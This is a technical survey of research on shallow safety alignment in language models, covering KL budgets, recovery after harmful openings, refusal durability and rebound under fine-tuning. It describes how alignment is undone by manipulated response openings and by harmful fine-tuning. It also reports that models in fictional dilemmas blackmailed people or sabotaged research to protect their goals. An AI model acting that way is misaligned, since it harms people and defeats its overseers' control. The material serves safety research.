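A base model is nearly as safe as its aligned version when its response starts with the right opening, so alignment training could achieve most of its visible effect by making such openings likely.

To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the aligned and base models at each token. At position t they computed

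KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<t) ),

where x is the instruction and y_<t is the harmful answer so far. For both families the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a fall from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

If the opening of a reply contains no refusal, the aligned model tends to continue much as the base model would. This makes it vulnerable to anything that changes the opening, including unlucky sampling, deliberate manipulation and later fine-tuning. Reasoning models also depend on their openings. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and the four models' average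 safety score fell from 58 to 37 out of 100.

Qi and colleagues describe the aligned models as using most of their KL "budget" on the first few tokens. This is the best argument for the view, because if training uses a limited budget on the opening first, a tighter one, chosen to prevent forgetting, should leave even less for the rest of the reply.

### Why the training signal is strongest at the start

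Bach and colleagues give two reasons why training concentrates on early tokens. Early predictions depend on less context, so the training signal reaches the relevant weights more directly. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that shape them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the last tokens affect only a few. These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because a language model uses the same weights at every position, and both reasons apply equally to pretraining, where models learn to predict late tokens without difficulty.

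Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation specific to refusals. When a model learns to imitate a token to which it already gives probability p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. The base model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, so the gradient there is large. Once the refusal is under way, the base model can predict much of the rest, so the gradients are smaller. They prove that if the base model's predictions approach certainty after some position, SFT and DPO will barely change the model beyond that point.

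Real models predict the next token with less certainty than the theorem assumes. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the gradient is still half its maximum size. The mechanism probably weakens learning at later positions without stopping it.

### What a small KL budget allows

A small average divergence can still allow large changes, contrary to the assumption behind the budget argument. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

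Suppose a model refuses harmful prompts 1% of the time and training raises this to 99%. Grouping all replies into refusals and the rest can only reduce the divergence, so the new model's KL from the old one on those prompts is at least

0.99 · log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 · log 99 ≈ 4.50 nats.

That is a large change, but the average over all prompts can be small even when the model's behavior almost completely reverses on a few of them. If harmful prompts make up 1% of traffic and the model's other replies stay the same, the average can be as low as 0.045 nats. The model in the first section's two-response example moved more than twice that far at β = 1 and still usually gave the evasive answer.

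The penalty averages divergence over the training prompts. If half of those prompts are harmful, the same change produces an average divergence of at least 2.25 nats, and a given β restricts it far more. How much a penalty limits alignment therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

*SAVeR²* reports a targeted change. Its model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts but very low on general prompts. But high divergence late in a reply does not prove that alignment is deep. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond, and both the aligned and unaligned versions differ from the base model at every position because the base model starts answering immediately. How often a model recovers after a bad opening is a better test of depth.

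### The closest model that reaches the target

The next step is to find out what the cheapest way of reaching 99% looks like. Call a reply aligned if it ends up refusing, even after a bad start, and let π₀ be the old model. For any new model π that gives aligned replies 99% of the time, the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 4.50 + 0.99 · KL(aligned replies) + 0.01 · KL(unaligned replies).

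The last two terms compare the new and old models' distributions within each group. They are zero only if the replies in each group keep their old proportions. The closest model is therefore

- π*(y) = 99 · π₀(y) for every aligned reply,
- π*(y) = π₀(y) / 99 for every unaligned reply.

This is a simple case of a theorem that *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies to language models. If certain features must occur with given frequencies, the distribution closest to the old one is the old one multiplied by an exponential function of those features. Preference tuning with β ≈ 0.109 has the same solution when the reward is 1 for aligned replies and 0 for the others. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes minimising KL under such constraints as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting, so a developer trying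 to preserve the old model should want π*.

Now consider any opening h, good or bad. Every aligned reply that begins with h has become 99 times as likely, and every unaligned one 99 times less likely. Dividing one by the other gives

new odds of an aligned ending after h = 9,801 × old odds after h.

The same factor applies after one token or after a hundred.

| Old chance of recovery after a bad opening | New chance |
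|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 |

So the exact optimum is not shallow wherever the old model gives recovery some probability. It becomes less reliable where recovery was extremely unlikely, as it may often be deep into a harmful reply. But the model that stays closest to the old one recovers most of the time from a bad opening where the old model had a 0.1% chance of recovering, which is the opposite of what the budget argument predicts.

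### When recovery earns no reward

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that shallow alignment is optimal under standard objectives. In Young's argument, the training signal at each position depends on how much the choice of the next token changes the harm expected from the reply, given the text so far. If the first k tokens determine whether a reply is harmful, later tokens cannot change that expectation, so the reward provides no gradient at their positions.

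The two results agree once their assumptions are clear. If every continuation of a bad opening counts as harmful, their probabilities all shrink by the same factor, so the model continues from that opening exactly as before. If some continuations count as recoveries, their odds rise by a factor of 9,801, which adds log 9,801 ≈ 9.19 to their log-odds. Young derives the same kind of effect for an objective that explicitly rewards recovery, where the reward adds a constant to the log-odds of a recovery token.

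Much therefore depends on how the reward scores a reply that starts badly and then stops. A reward model might reasonably score such a reply as harmful if it has already given away something dangerous. A graded score would rate one bad sentence as less harmful than a complete set of instructions, and so would keep rewarding the model for stopping.

Existing preference data may not reward late improvement much. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on shortened responses. With one dataset, accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with only the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% with the first 25%. Most of the usable signal was in the first part of a response, though this is still far more than a few tokens. The experiment tested judgements of general quality, not recovery from harmful openings.

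### Why training may not reach the optimum

Even if recovery earns full reward, training may never find the closest model. Suppose the old model opens with a refusal 0.9% of the time and always sticks to it. After any other opening, it recovers 0.1% of the time, for a total refusal rate of 1%. The table compares three ways of changing the model.

| | Old model | Closest model | New openings only | New openings and recovery |
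|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal | 0.9% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Recovers after a bad opening | 0.1% | 91% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Aligned replies overall | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| KL from the old model, in nats | 0 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.67 |

The model that changes only the openings of its responses is 0.10 nats further from the old model than the closest one is. The KL penalty therefore favours deeper changes, but so weakly that training could easily fail to produce them.

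Adding recovery to this shallow model raises KL(π ‖ π₀) by only 0.06 nats, because that divergence averages over the new model's replies and few of those open badly. The same change raises KL(π₀ ‖ π) by about 2.3 nats, because the old model nearly always opens badly. Shenfeld and colleagues used KL(π₀ ‖ π) to predict forgetting. If their law held across kinds of prompts, deeper safety training could lead to more forgetting, but distance has predicted forgetting poorly when the tasks differ.

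The same rarity that makes recovery cheap also makes it hard to learn. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, show that for a small update, the change in the share of aligned replies is a sum over all possible openings:

ΔS = Σ_h π(h) · Σ_i q(i | h) · Δπ(i | h).

Here π(h) is the probability that the model writes opening h, Δπ(i | h) is the change in the probability of the next token i, and q(i | h) is the probability that the reply is aligned after that token. An opening that the model writes 1% of the time has a weight of 0.01. In the example, raising recovery from 0.1% to 91% increases the shallow model's overall share of safe replies by only 0.9 percentage points.

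Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce a recovery unless the model produces one during training. About nine in ten of the old model's aligned replies open with a refusal, so the first updates mostly reinforce refusal openings. Once 99% of the model's replies open that way, only about one in 100,000 starts badly and then recovers. A run with 10,000 harmful prompts and eight replies to each would probably contain at most one such reply.

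SFT has a different problem, which is that its training data contains many examples of continuing a refusal and practically none of returning to one after a harmful opening. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example refusals would not naturally begin with part of a harmful answer. Stronger gradients at later positions would not fix this, because the data would still lack examples of recovery.

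### Training on bad openings

If missing examples make alignment shallow, supplying them should deepen it without requiring a large change elsewhere. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse immediately half of the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the original model's replies, a form of replay.

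This training made the model diverge more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content in 57.0% of cases and the retrained one in 4.5%. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That is a small loss for a large gain in depth, though there could be losses that this one benchmark doesn't measure.

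Peng and colleagues did something similar with reinforcement learning. They started the model's reasoning with unsafe text from another model for some harmful prompts, and with overcautious text for some harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final response, so the model had to abandon the bad start to earn it. They trained two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Compared with the same kind of training without the flawed openings, safety scores improved by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. The models also became more helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They kept their mathematical ability, but 3,000 of the 5,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, so this is weak evidence that the method would preserve untrained abilities.

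Bach and colleagues deepened alignment without changing any weights. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the scores of tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the aligned one. On harmful prompts, this kept the divergence from the base model between about 6 and 10 throughout the reply. Harmful completions after a bad opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores moved by less than a point on seven of nine benchmarks, but fell by 1.2 points on MMLU and 4.7 on ToxiGen. A model can evidently move far from its base on harmful text and keep most of its abilities.

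These experiments contradict the claim that preserving old abilities requires shallow alignment. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues measured is real, but the lack of bad openings in training and rewards that ignore recovery explain it better than closeness to the old model does. None of these studies tested the claim directly, which would mean varying the strength of a KL penalty or a replay mix, holding the refusal rate fixed, and measuring recovery after bad openings.

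The view is more convincing about the range of prompts that alignment reaches. The closest model changes its replies only to prompts that the target covers. If a harmful request takes a form the target leaves out, the smallest change is no change, and the model still refuses it 1% of the time. Shared weights may carry the new behaviour over to such prompts, but a penalty or replay data that covers them works against this. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures on disguised requests to shallow alignment that lacks deep reasoning. A method that preserves the old model's replies to everything outside the safety data could preserve those failures too.

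## The view that durability depends on what is taught

On this view, how long new behaviour lasts depends more on what the training teaches than on how much it changes the model. Limiting change would then not always make alignment shallow, and developers would not always have to choose between keeping a model's old abilities and making its new behaviour last. A single stock refusal for every harmful request is unlike the rest of the model's language, so later training might easily overwrite it. Learning to explain what is wrong with a request draws on abilities the model already has, so this behaviour might last longer and do less damage to those abilities.

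### Refusals as arbitrary strings

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) make this argument about refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They gave two instruction-tuned models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. They call stock refusals an "outlier mode", meaning that the base model assigns them low probability and they hardly vary with the prompt.

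If this is right, a model should learn a stock refusal much as it learns any other fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but irrelevant sentence, or a safe reply written for each prompt. It learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps but never came close to reproducing the tailored replies. This is weak evidence, because any fixed sentence is easy to learn and no model could predict the exact wording of a reply it has never seen.

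For the same four harmful prompts, the team also measured gradients, which show how strongly each kind of reply would change the output layer of Llama-3-8B at the start of training. The last column compares the direction of that change with the direction for a fixed refusal.

| Reply to learn | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
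| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Reply written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a token of a tailored reply. The norm for the refusal was eight times as large as for the tailored reply, as expected for such unlikely tokens. It was also close to the norm for the arbitrary sentence, as the outlier account predicts. Adding a fixed explanation removed only part of the difference, so the reply also seems to need a connection to the particular request.

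These figures cover one layer, before any training. Reply length may explain some of the gap, since a long reply contains many tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding words.

### Further training after supervised fine-tuning

To create natural replies, Zhang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to analyse why a request was harmful and respond on that basis. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still opened with a conventional refusal 93.9% of the time, so they weakened its refusals by training it briefly on 100 harmful examples and removing a refusal-linked direction from its last layer. The share of replies with such openings fell to 0.2%, and the average reply grew from 36 to 117 words.

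They then fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The replies to the harmful instructions were either stock refusals, an instruction-tuned model's usual replies, or the new natural replies. Finally, they trained each model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions with no safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The last column is the percentage of safe responses after the final stage divided by the percentage before it.

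| Model and safety replies | Before further training | After | Rise in points | Share of safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17.3 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, usual | 18.3 | 73.2 | 54.9 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, natural | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 | 33% |
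| Llama-3-8B, fixed | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, usual | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, natural | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 | 61% |

Natural replies gave the safest model at both stages in all three settings. But a model can end up safer because it started safer, even if its alignment is no more durable. On Qwen, the harmful rate rose more with natural replies than with fixed refusals. On Mistral it rose slightly less, and the difference was large only on Llama. The usual replies lost the fewest points on both Qwen and Mistral.

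Measuring the rise in harmful rate in percentage points makes models that start safer look worse, because they have more safety to lose. In another run on Llama, the team trained the model to give fixed refusals even after a harmful opening. Its harmful rate rose by only 4.6 points, but it started at 77.4%, so the model had little safety to lose. The share of safety kept is a better measure here, and by that measure natural replies beat fixed refusals in every setting, though they still did worse than the usual replies on Qwen.

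The same kind of training on harmful openings, which teaches a model to refuse later in a reply, made fixed refusals safer on Mistral at first but did not make them durable. The harmful rate was initially 15.7% instead of 23.9%, but after further training it was 85.2%, almost the same as for ordinary fixed refusals.

The strongest evidence for natural replies comes from a test in which Llama-3-8B was then trained on school mathematics. With fixed refusals, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2%. With natural replies, the share fell from 67.7% to 34.2%, so the gap between the two methods grew from 7 points to 18.

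It is unclear which property of the natural replies helped. They were about three times as long as the same model's unaltered replies and much longer than a stock refusal, so 1,000 examples contained far more safety text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, connection to the prompt and likelihood under the original model.

Explanations also risk giving away useful details. Under a loose definition of actionable harmful content, Llama produced it for 20.8% of requests with natural replies and 23.5% with fixed refusals. Under a stricter definition, the rate was higher with natural replies, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%.

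### Natural replies in preference tuning

The case is weaker for preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on three instruction-tuned models, using either a dataset's existing preference pairs or pairs built from each model's own responses. To build these pairs, they sampled 50 responses to each prompt and used two scoring models to choose a safe and helpful response and a worse one. The table shows the rates of harmful responses before and after further training on ordinary instructions.

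| Model | Dataset's pairs | Natural pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

The models trained on natural pairs ended 2 to 4 points safer than their counterparts, but two of the three lost more points. The share of safety kept differed by at most about 4 points between the two kinds of pairs. Mistral is the most worrying case because it was almost perfectly safe after DPO, yet ordinary training removed most of that safety whichever pairs it had learned from.

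A smaller experiment on Alpaca-7B better supports the idea that safety training lasts longer when it uses responses the model already finds likely. The preferred responses all came from a single pool of the model's own responses and had passed a safety filter. Only the rule for choosing among them changed. When the preferred response was the one the model found most likely per token, the harmful rate rose from 14.8% to 58.6% after further training. When it was the least likely one, the rate rose from 12.9% to 65.8%. Training on the likely responses therefore made the model slightly less safe at first, but safer after further training, than training on the unlikely ones.

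Even this comparison did not hold length fixed. Zhang and colleagues' selection rule, which weighs safety and helpfulness, ended at 60.8%, almost the same as the 61.0% from choosing a safe response at random. The starting rates in this experiment were also far below the 58.1% in the main experiment, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

In the supervised experiments, models whose safety replies were less likely under the original model tended to lose more safety. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across all settings, where likelihood would account for about 8% of the variation. A developer could use likelihood to screen possible training replies, but would still need to test how long the resulting behaviour lasts.

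### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI studied much broader content. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning data, and a baseline on standard data alone with the same amount of computing power.

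The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The benefits also spread between subjects. A model that received only health conversations in its 5% did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, it scored 40.0% on avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 13.6% for the baseline.

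Another control shows that the reward was responsible. The team trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. The choice of reward can evidently determine how far behaviour spreads, even when the prompts are identical.

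Separate tests found no loss of capability relative to the baseline:

| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant, and the other two were not. The comparison shows no measurable alignment tax from replacing 5% of the model's ordinary training. It does not show how either model compares with its version before reinforcement learning. The error bars reflect variation among test samples, not among training runs, so some of the gains could be due to luck.

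The training made the model more cautious. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Refusals cannot explain most of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only cases that both models had answered. In this comparison, the two models scored almost the same on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, so refusals may explain more of any gains there.

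### Steering and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to push the models towards bad behaviour with prompts. Prompting them to act as a careless and misleading medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, less than half the baseline's drop.

Helpful steering still worked. Prompting for careful medical guidance raised the baseline's score by 0.088 and the trait-trained model's by 0.093, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions about its role. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this "selective persistence". But the training had already rewarded much the same behaviour. A stricter test would prompt for a legitimate change that goes against the model's trained behaviour, such as blunter feedback.

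In the test most relevant to durability, two models were fine-tuned to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
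| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour in the trait-trained model. Its scores on the three broader evaluations fell by 0.26 less on average. It was still nearly as able to learn the new, harmful task, so it had not become rigid in the way the stability-plasticity dilemma would suggest.

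The cause is uncertain, however. The trait-trained model had also received a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, which might itself make behaviour harder to change. This is plausible because *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers varied less when a prompt gave them a persona. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the fine-tuning evidence preliminary. The prompting result is not affected, since both models in that test had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. Repeating the fine-tuning test with the baseline from the prompting test would show how much the beneficial traits contributed.

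### How far the models moved

The OpenAI results contradict the claim that a model must lose capability to gain lasting alignment. Zhang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues measured ordinary usefulness only by how many words a model's responses shared with reference answers. After supervised fine-tuning, this score was about the same for every kind of safety reply. After DPO, it was 1 to 2 points lower with natural pairs, though the gap almost disappeared after further training. The score can also fall just because answers get longer.

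Neither study reported KL divergence or the distance between weights, so neither can show that a small change produced durable alignment. The OpenAI model may have moved a long way from its starting point in directions that did not harm the tested skills.

The smaller gradients for natural replies are not conclusive either. The KL divergence of a new model from an old one equals the old model's average total loss on the new model's replies, minus the entropy of those replies (a measure of how varied they are). A fixed refusal has zero entropy, so the divergence equals the loss. If the refusal has ten tokens, each with the loss of 6.74 nats from the gradient experiment, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of about 67 nats from the original.

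Now suppose the natural replies have 150 tokens, each with a loss of 1.23 nats. The total surprise is much larger, about 185 nats, but variety reduces the divergence:

| Entropy of natural replies, in nats per token | KL from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 |
| 0.78 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 35 |

Training on natural replies could therefore move the model either half as far as training on a stock refusal or more than one and a half times as far, even though each token is easier to learn. To find out which, researchers would have to measure both how varied and how likely the trained model's replies are. They could then compare models that had moved equally far and see whether the content of their training still affected how long the alignment lasted.

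### Teaching reasons, and teaching them early

If content matters, a model might learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research to protect its goals. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of this misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

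The team got the same improvement from a dataset about a tenth of the size, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them. This makes it unlikely that the model had just memorised how to act in one kind of test. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training also rewarded harmlessness, so it reinforced those benefits and didn't test whether they would survive training that worked against them.

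*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a harder test, on models that had learned a character before further reinforcement learning. Some had learned rules grounded in values, while others had only been assigned rules. After ordinary training on code, a taught preference for America was 77.0% in the first group and 59.5% in the second. After training that rewarded cheating, the first group lied in 20.0% of cases on an honesty test and the second in 29.4%.

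These differences favour teaching values, but in the same experiments a taught preference about cheese mostly survived training that weakened the preference for America. In one control with harmless prompts, the cheese preference stayed between 90.0% and 99.7%, while the preference for America ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. A preference about cheese is hardly a deep value, so moral depth cannot be the only thing that makes a trait last.

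Other studies link what a model is taught to its resistance to prompts, but not to its resistance to later training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. The more alike the values in a set were in meaning, the harder the model was to derail with a bad opening (rank correlation of 0.43). In *Open Character Training* (2025), models that also trained on their own reflections about their character stayed in character more reliably than models that only imitated examples.

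Durability may also depend on when a model learns its values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain 3-billion-parameter models. Some models saw the reflections throughout pretraining and others only near the end. After giving all the models the same post-training, the team trained them further on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model then followed the taught values less well, but those that had seen the reflections from the start followed them better than the others both before and after the chemistry training.

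Models that had learned their values early were not clearly better at keeping their refusals. About 2% of direct harmful requests succeeded before the chemistry training, and between 20% and 60% succeeded afterwards. A model can thus keep some of its taught preferences while losing the refusals that developers expect to follow from them.

Later training that conflicts with the taught values may do even more damage. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studied alignment training done between pretraining and post-training, mostly in one simple setting, and found that small amounts of conflicting data could override the motivation a model had learned.

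## Whether stronger alignment reverts faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that more alignment training makes a model easier to push back to its earlier behaviour, though one would expect the opposite. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than its alignment did, can return it close to that behaviour. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour while developers try to align it. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that behaviour when further training pushes against the alignment, and to return faster the more alignment training it has had.

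### Training as compression

A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so lowering the training loss and compressing the data are the same task. Ji and colleagues treat all the stages of training as one job, in which a model of limited size compresses several datasets together. They consider a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (a later disturbance). As D₃ grows, their theorem gives

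change in compression of D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × change in compression of D₁.

If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance affects compression of the alignment data roughly a million times as much as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with stiffness proportional to size. The same force acts on both springs, so the softer one, which represents the alignment data, stretches much further.

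A small example shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose 10,000 pretraining texts show someone complying with a certain kind of harmful request, and alignment adds 100 refusals. A model that fits the pooled data exactly refuses 100 times in 10,100, or 0.990% of the time. Ten more examples of compliance lower this to 0.989%. The loss on a refusal rises by about 0.00099 nats, and the loss on a compliant text falls by about 0.0000099. The first change is 100 times the second, which is also the ratio of the datasets' sizes.

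In this example, the loss on the larger dataset falls because the new data resemble it, whereas in the theorem both measures of compression move in the same direction. That direction is unclear because Ji and colleagues define their normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but they describe a rise as worse compression.

A bigger problem is that a model fitted to pooled data would hardly be aligned. The model in the example refuses only 1% of requests, while real aligned models refuse nearly all direct requests of this kind. They can because alignment training comes after pretraining and doesn't have to compete with it. Later fine-tuning has the same advantage over alignment. Alignment may therefore be fragile because other training follows it, not because its dataset is small. A theorem about joint training cannot be used to tell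 which explanation is right.

Sequential training can also cause damage as it proceeds, which a comparison of dataset sizes would miss. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, can begin with updates almost perpendicular to the weight directions that safety depends on, then curve into those directions as the weights move.

The theorem does not imply rebound either. In the spring analogy, more alignment data make a stiffer spring, which the same force should stretch less. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the argument for rebound, which is that deeper alignment takes a model further from its stable pretrained state and so creates a stronger restoring force. This is a separate assumption that only experiments can support.

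### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. For every pair of checkpoints from the same run, they trained each one on responses from the other, which gave 27 comparisons. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's responses produced the lower training loss in all 27, by 0.026 on average, with gaps from 0.0002 to 0.096.

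The consistency is impressive, but the loss depends on both how varied the responses are and how far the model is from them. If earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable responses, going backwards would produce a lower loss even if both directions required equally large changes. The comparisons were also between stages of fine-tuning, so none measured a return to the pretrained model.

The rebound test had two stages:

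1. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples. These were either favourable film reviews or safe replies to questions.
2. They trained each resulting model on 100 to 2,000 "negative" examples, which were unfavourable reviews or unsafe replies.

Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during training on negative examples and ended lower than those of the other models. The fall was steep over the first few negative examples and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, since by then the model is close to its pretrained behaviour.

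A more strongly aligned model can lose safety faster even if its alignment is equally durable. Suppose an unaligned model is safe 30% of the time, and every 100 harmful examples remove half of whatever safety an aligned model has gained. A model that starts at 90% falls to 60% and then 45%, while one that starts at 60% falls to 45% and then 37.5%. The first loses percentage points twice as fast but is safer throughout. The important part of Ji and colleagues' result is therefore that the most heavily trained models finished lowest, reversing the original order.

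They also found that the initial fall was faster, and the later decline slower, in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of TinyLlama after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. In further tests on film reviews, they found elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter model and in TinyLlama versions with as little as 0.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. The pattern remained when they used DPO for the second stage. It also remained when they trained for unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones second, so rebound is evidently not specific to good behaviour.

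These trends fit the theory, but they may have a simpler explanation. The negative examples taught the opposite behaviour directly, so a fast fall might show only that the model learned the new data quickly. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, which would produce the same trend with size. Data that favour neither behaviour would better test whether models return to their pretrained state without being trained towards it.

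### Rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang and colleagues derive a kind of rebound from the SFT update, without assuming joint training. The previous sections used their formula for how each opening contributes to the share of aligned replies. The paper then splits the change in that share into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends only on the current model.

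The simplest version treats each reply as a single token and assumes that training on one reply does not directly change the score of another. Let a be the share of aligned replies, A_i the probability of reply i among the aligned ones, and U_i its probability among the unaligned ones. Let π_i be the reply's overall probability under the model and p_i its share of the training data. The derivation has three steps:

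1. One SFT step changes the score of reply i by η(p_i − π_i), where η is the learning rate.
2. For small changes in the scores, the share of aligned replies changes by a(1 − a) times the sum of (A_i − U_i) × the change in score i.
3. Substituting the first expression into the second and separating the terms in p from those in π gives

Δa ≈ η · a(1 − a) · (D + R),

D = Σ (A_i − U_i) p_i,

R = −a Σ A_i² + (1 − a) Σ U_i².

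D is the driving force and R is the rebound force. The sum Σ A_i² is the chance that two random aligned replies are identical. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same refusal and 0.1 if it gives ten different refusals equally often.

Suppose 90% of replies are aligned and the unaligned ones are spread evenly over ten possible replies. If the aligned replies are all the same refusal, R = −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are split evenly among ten refusals, R = −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, so the force is about 11 times weaker.

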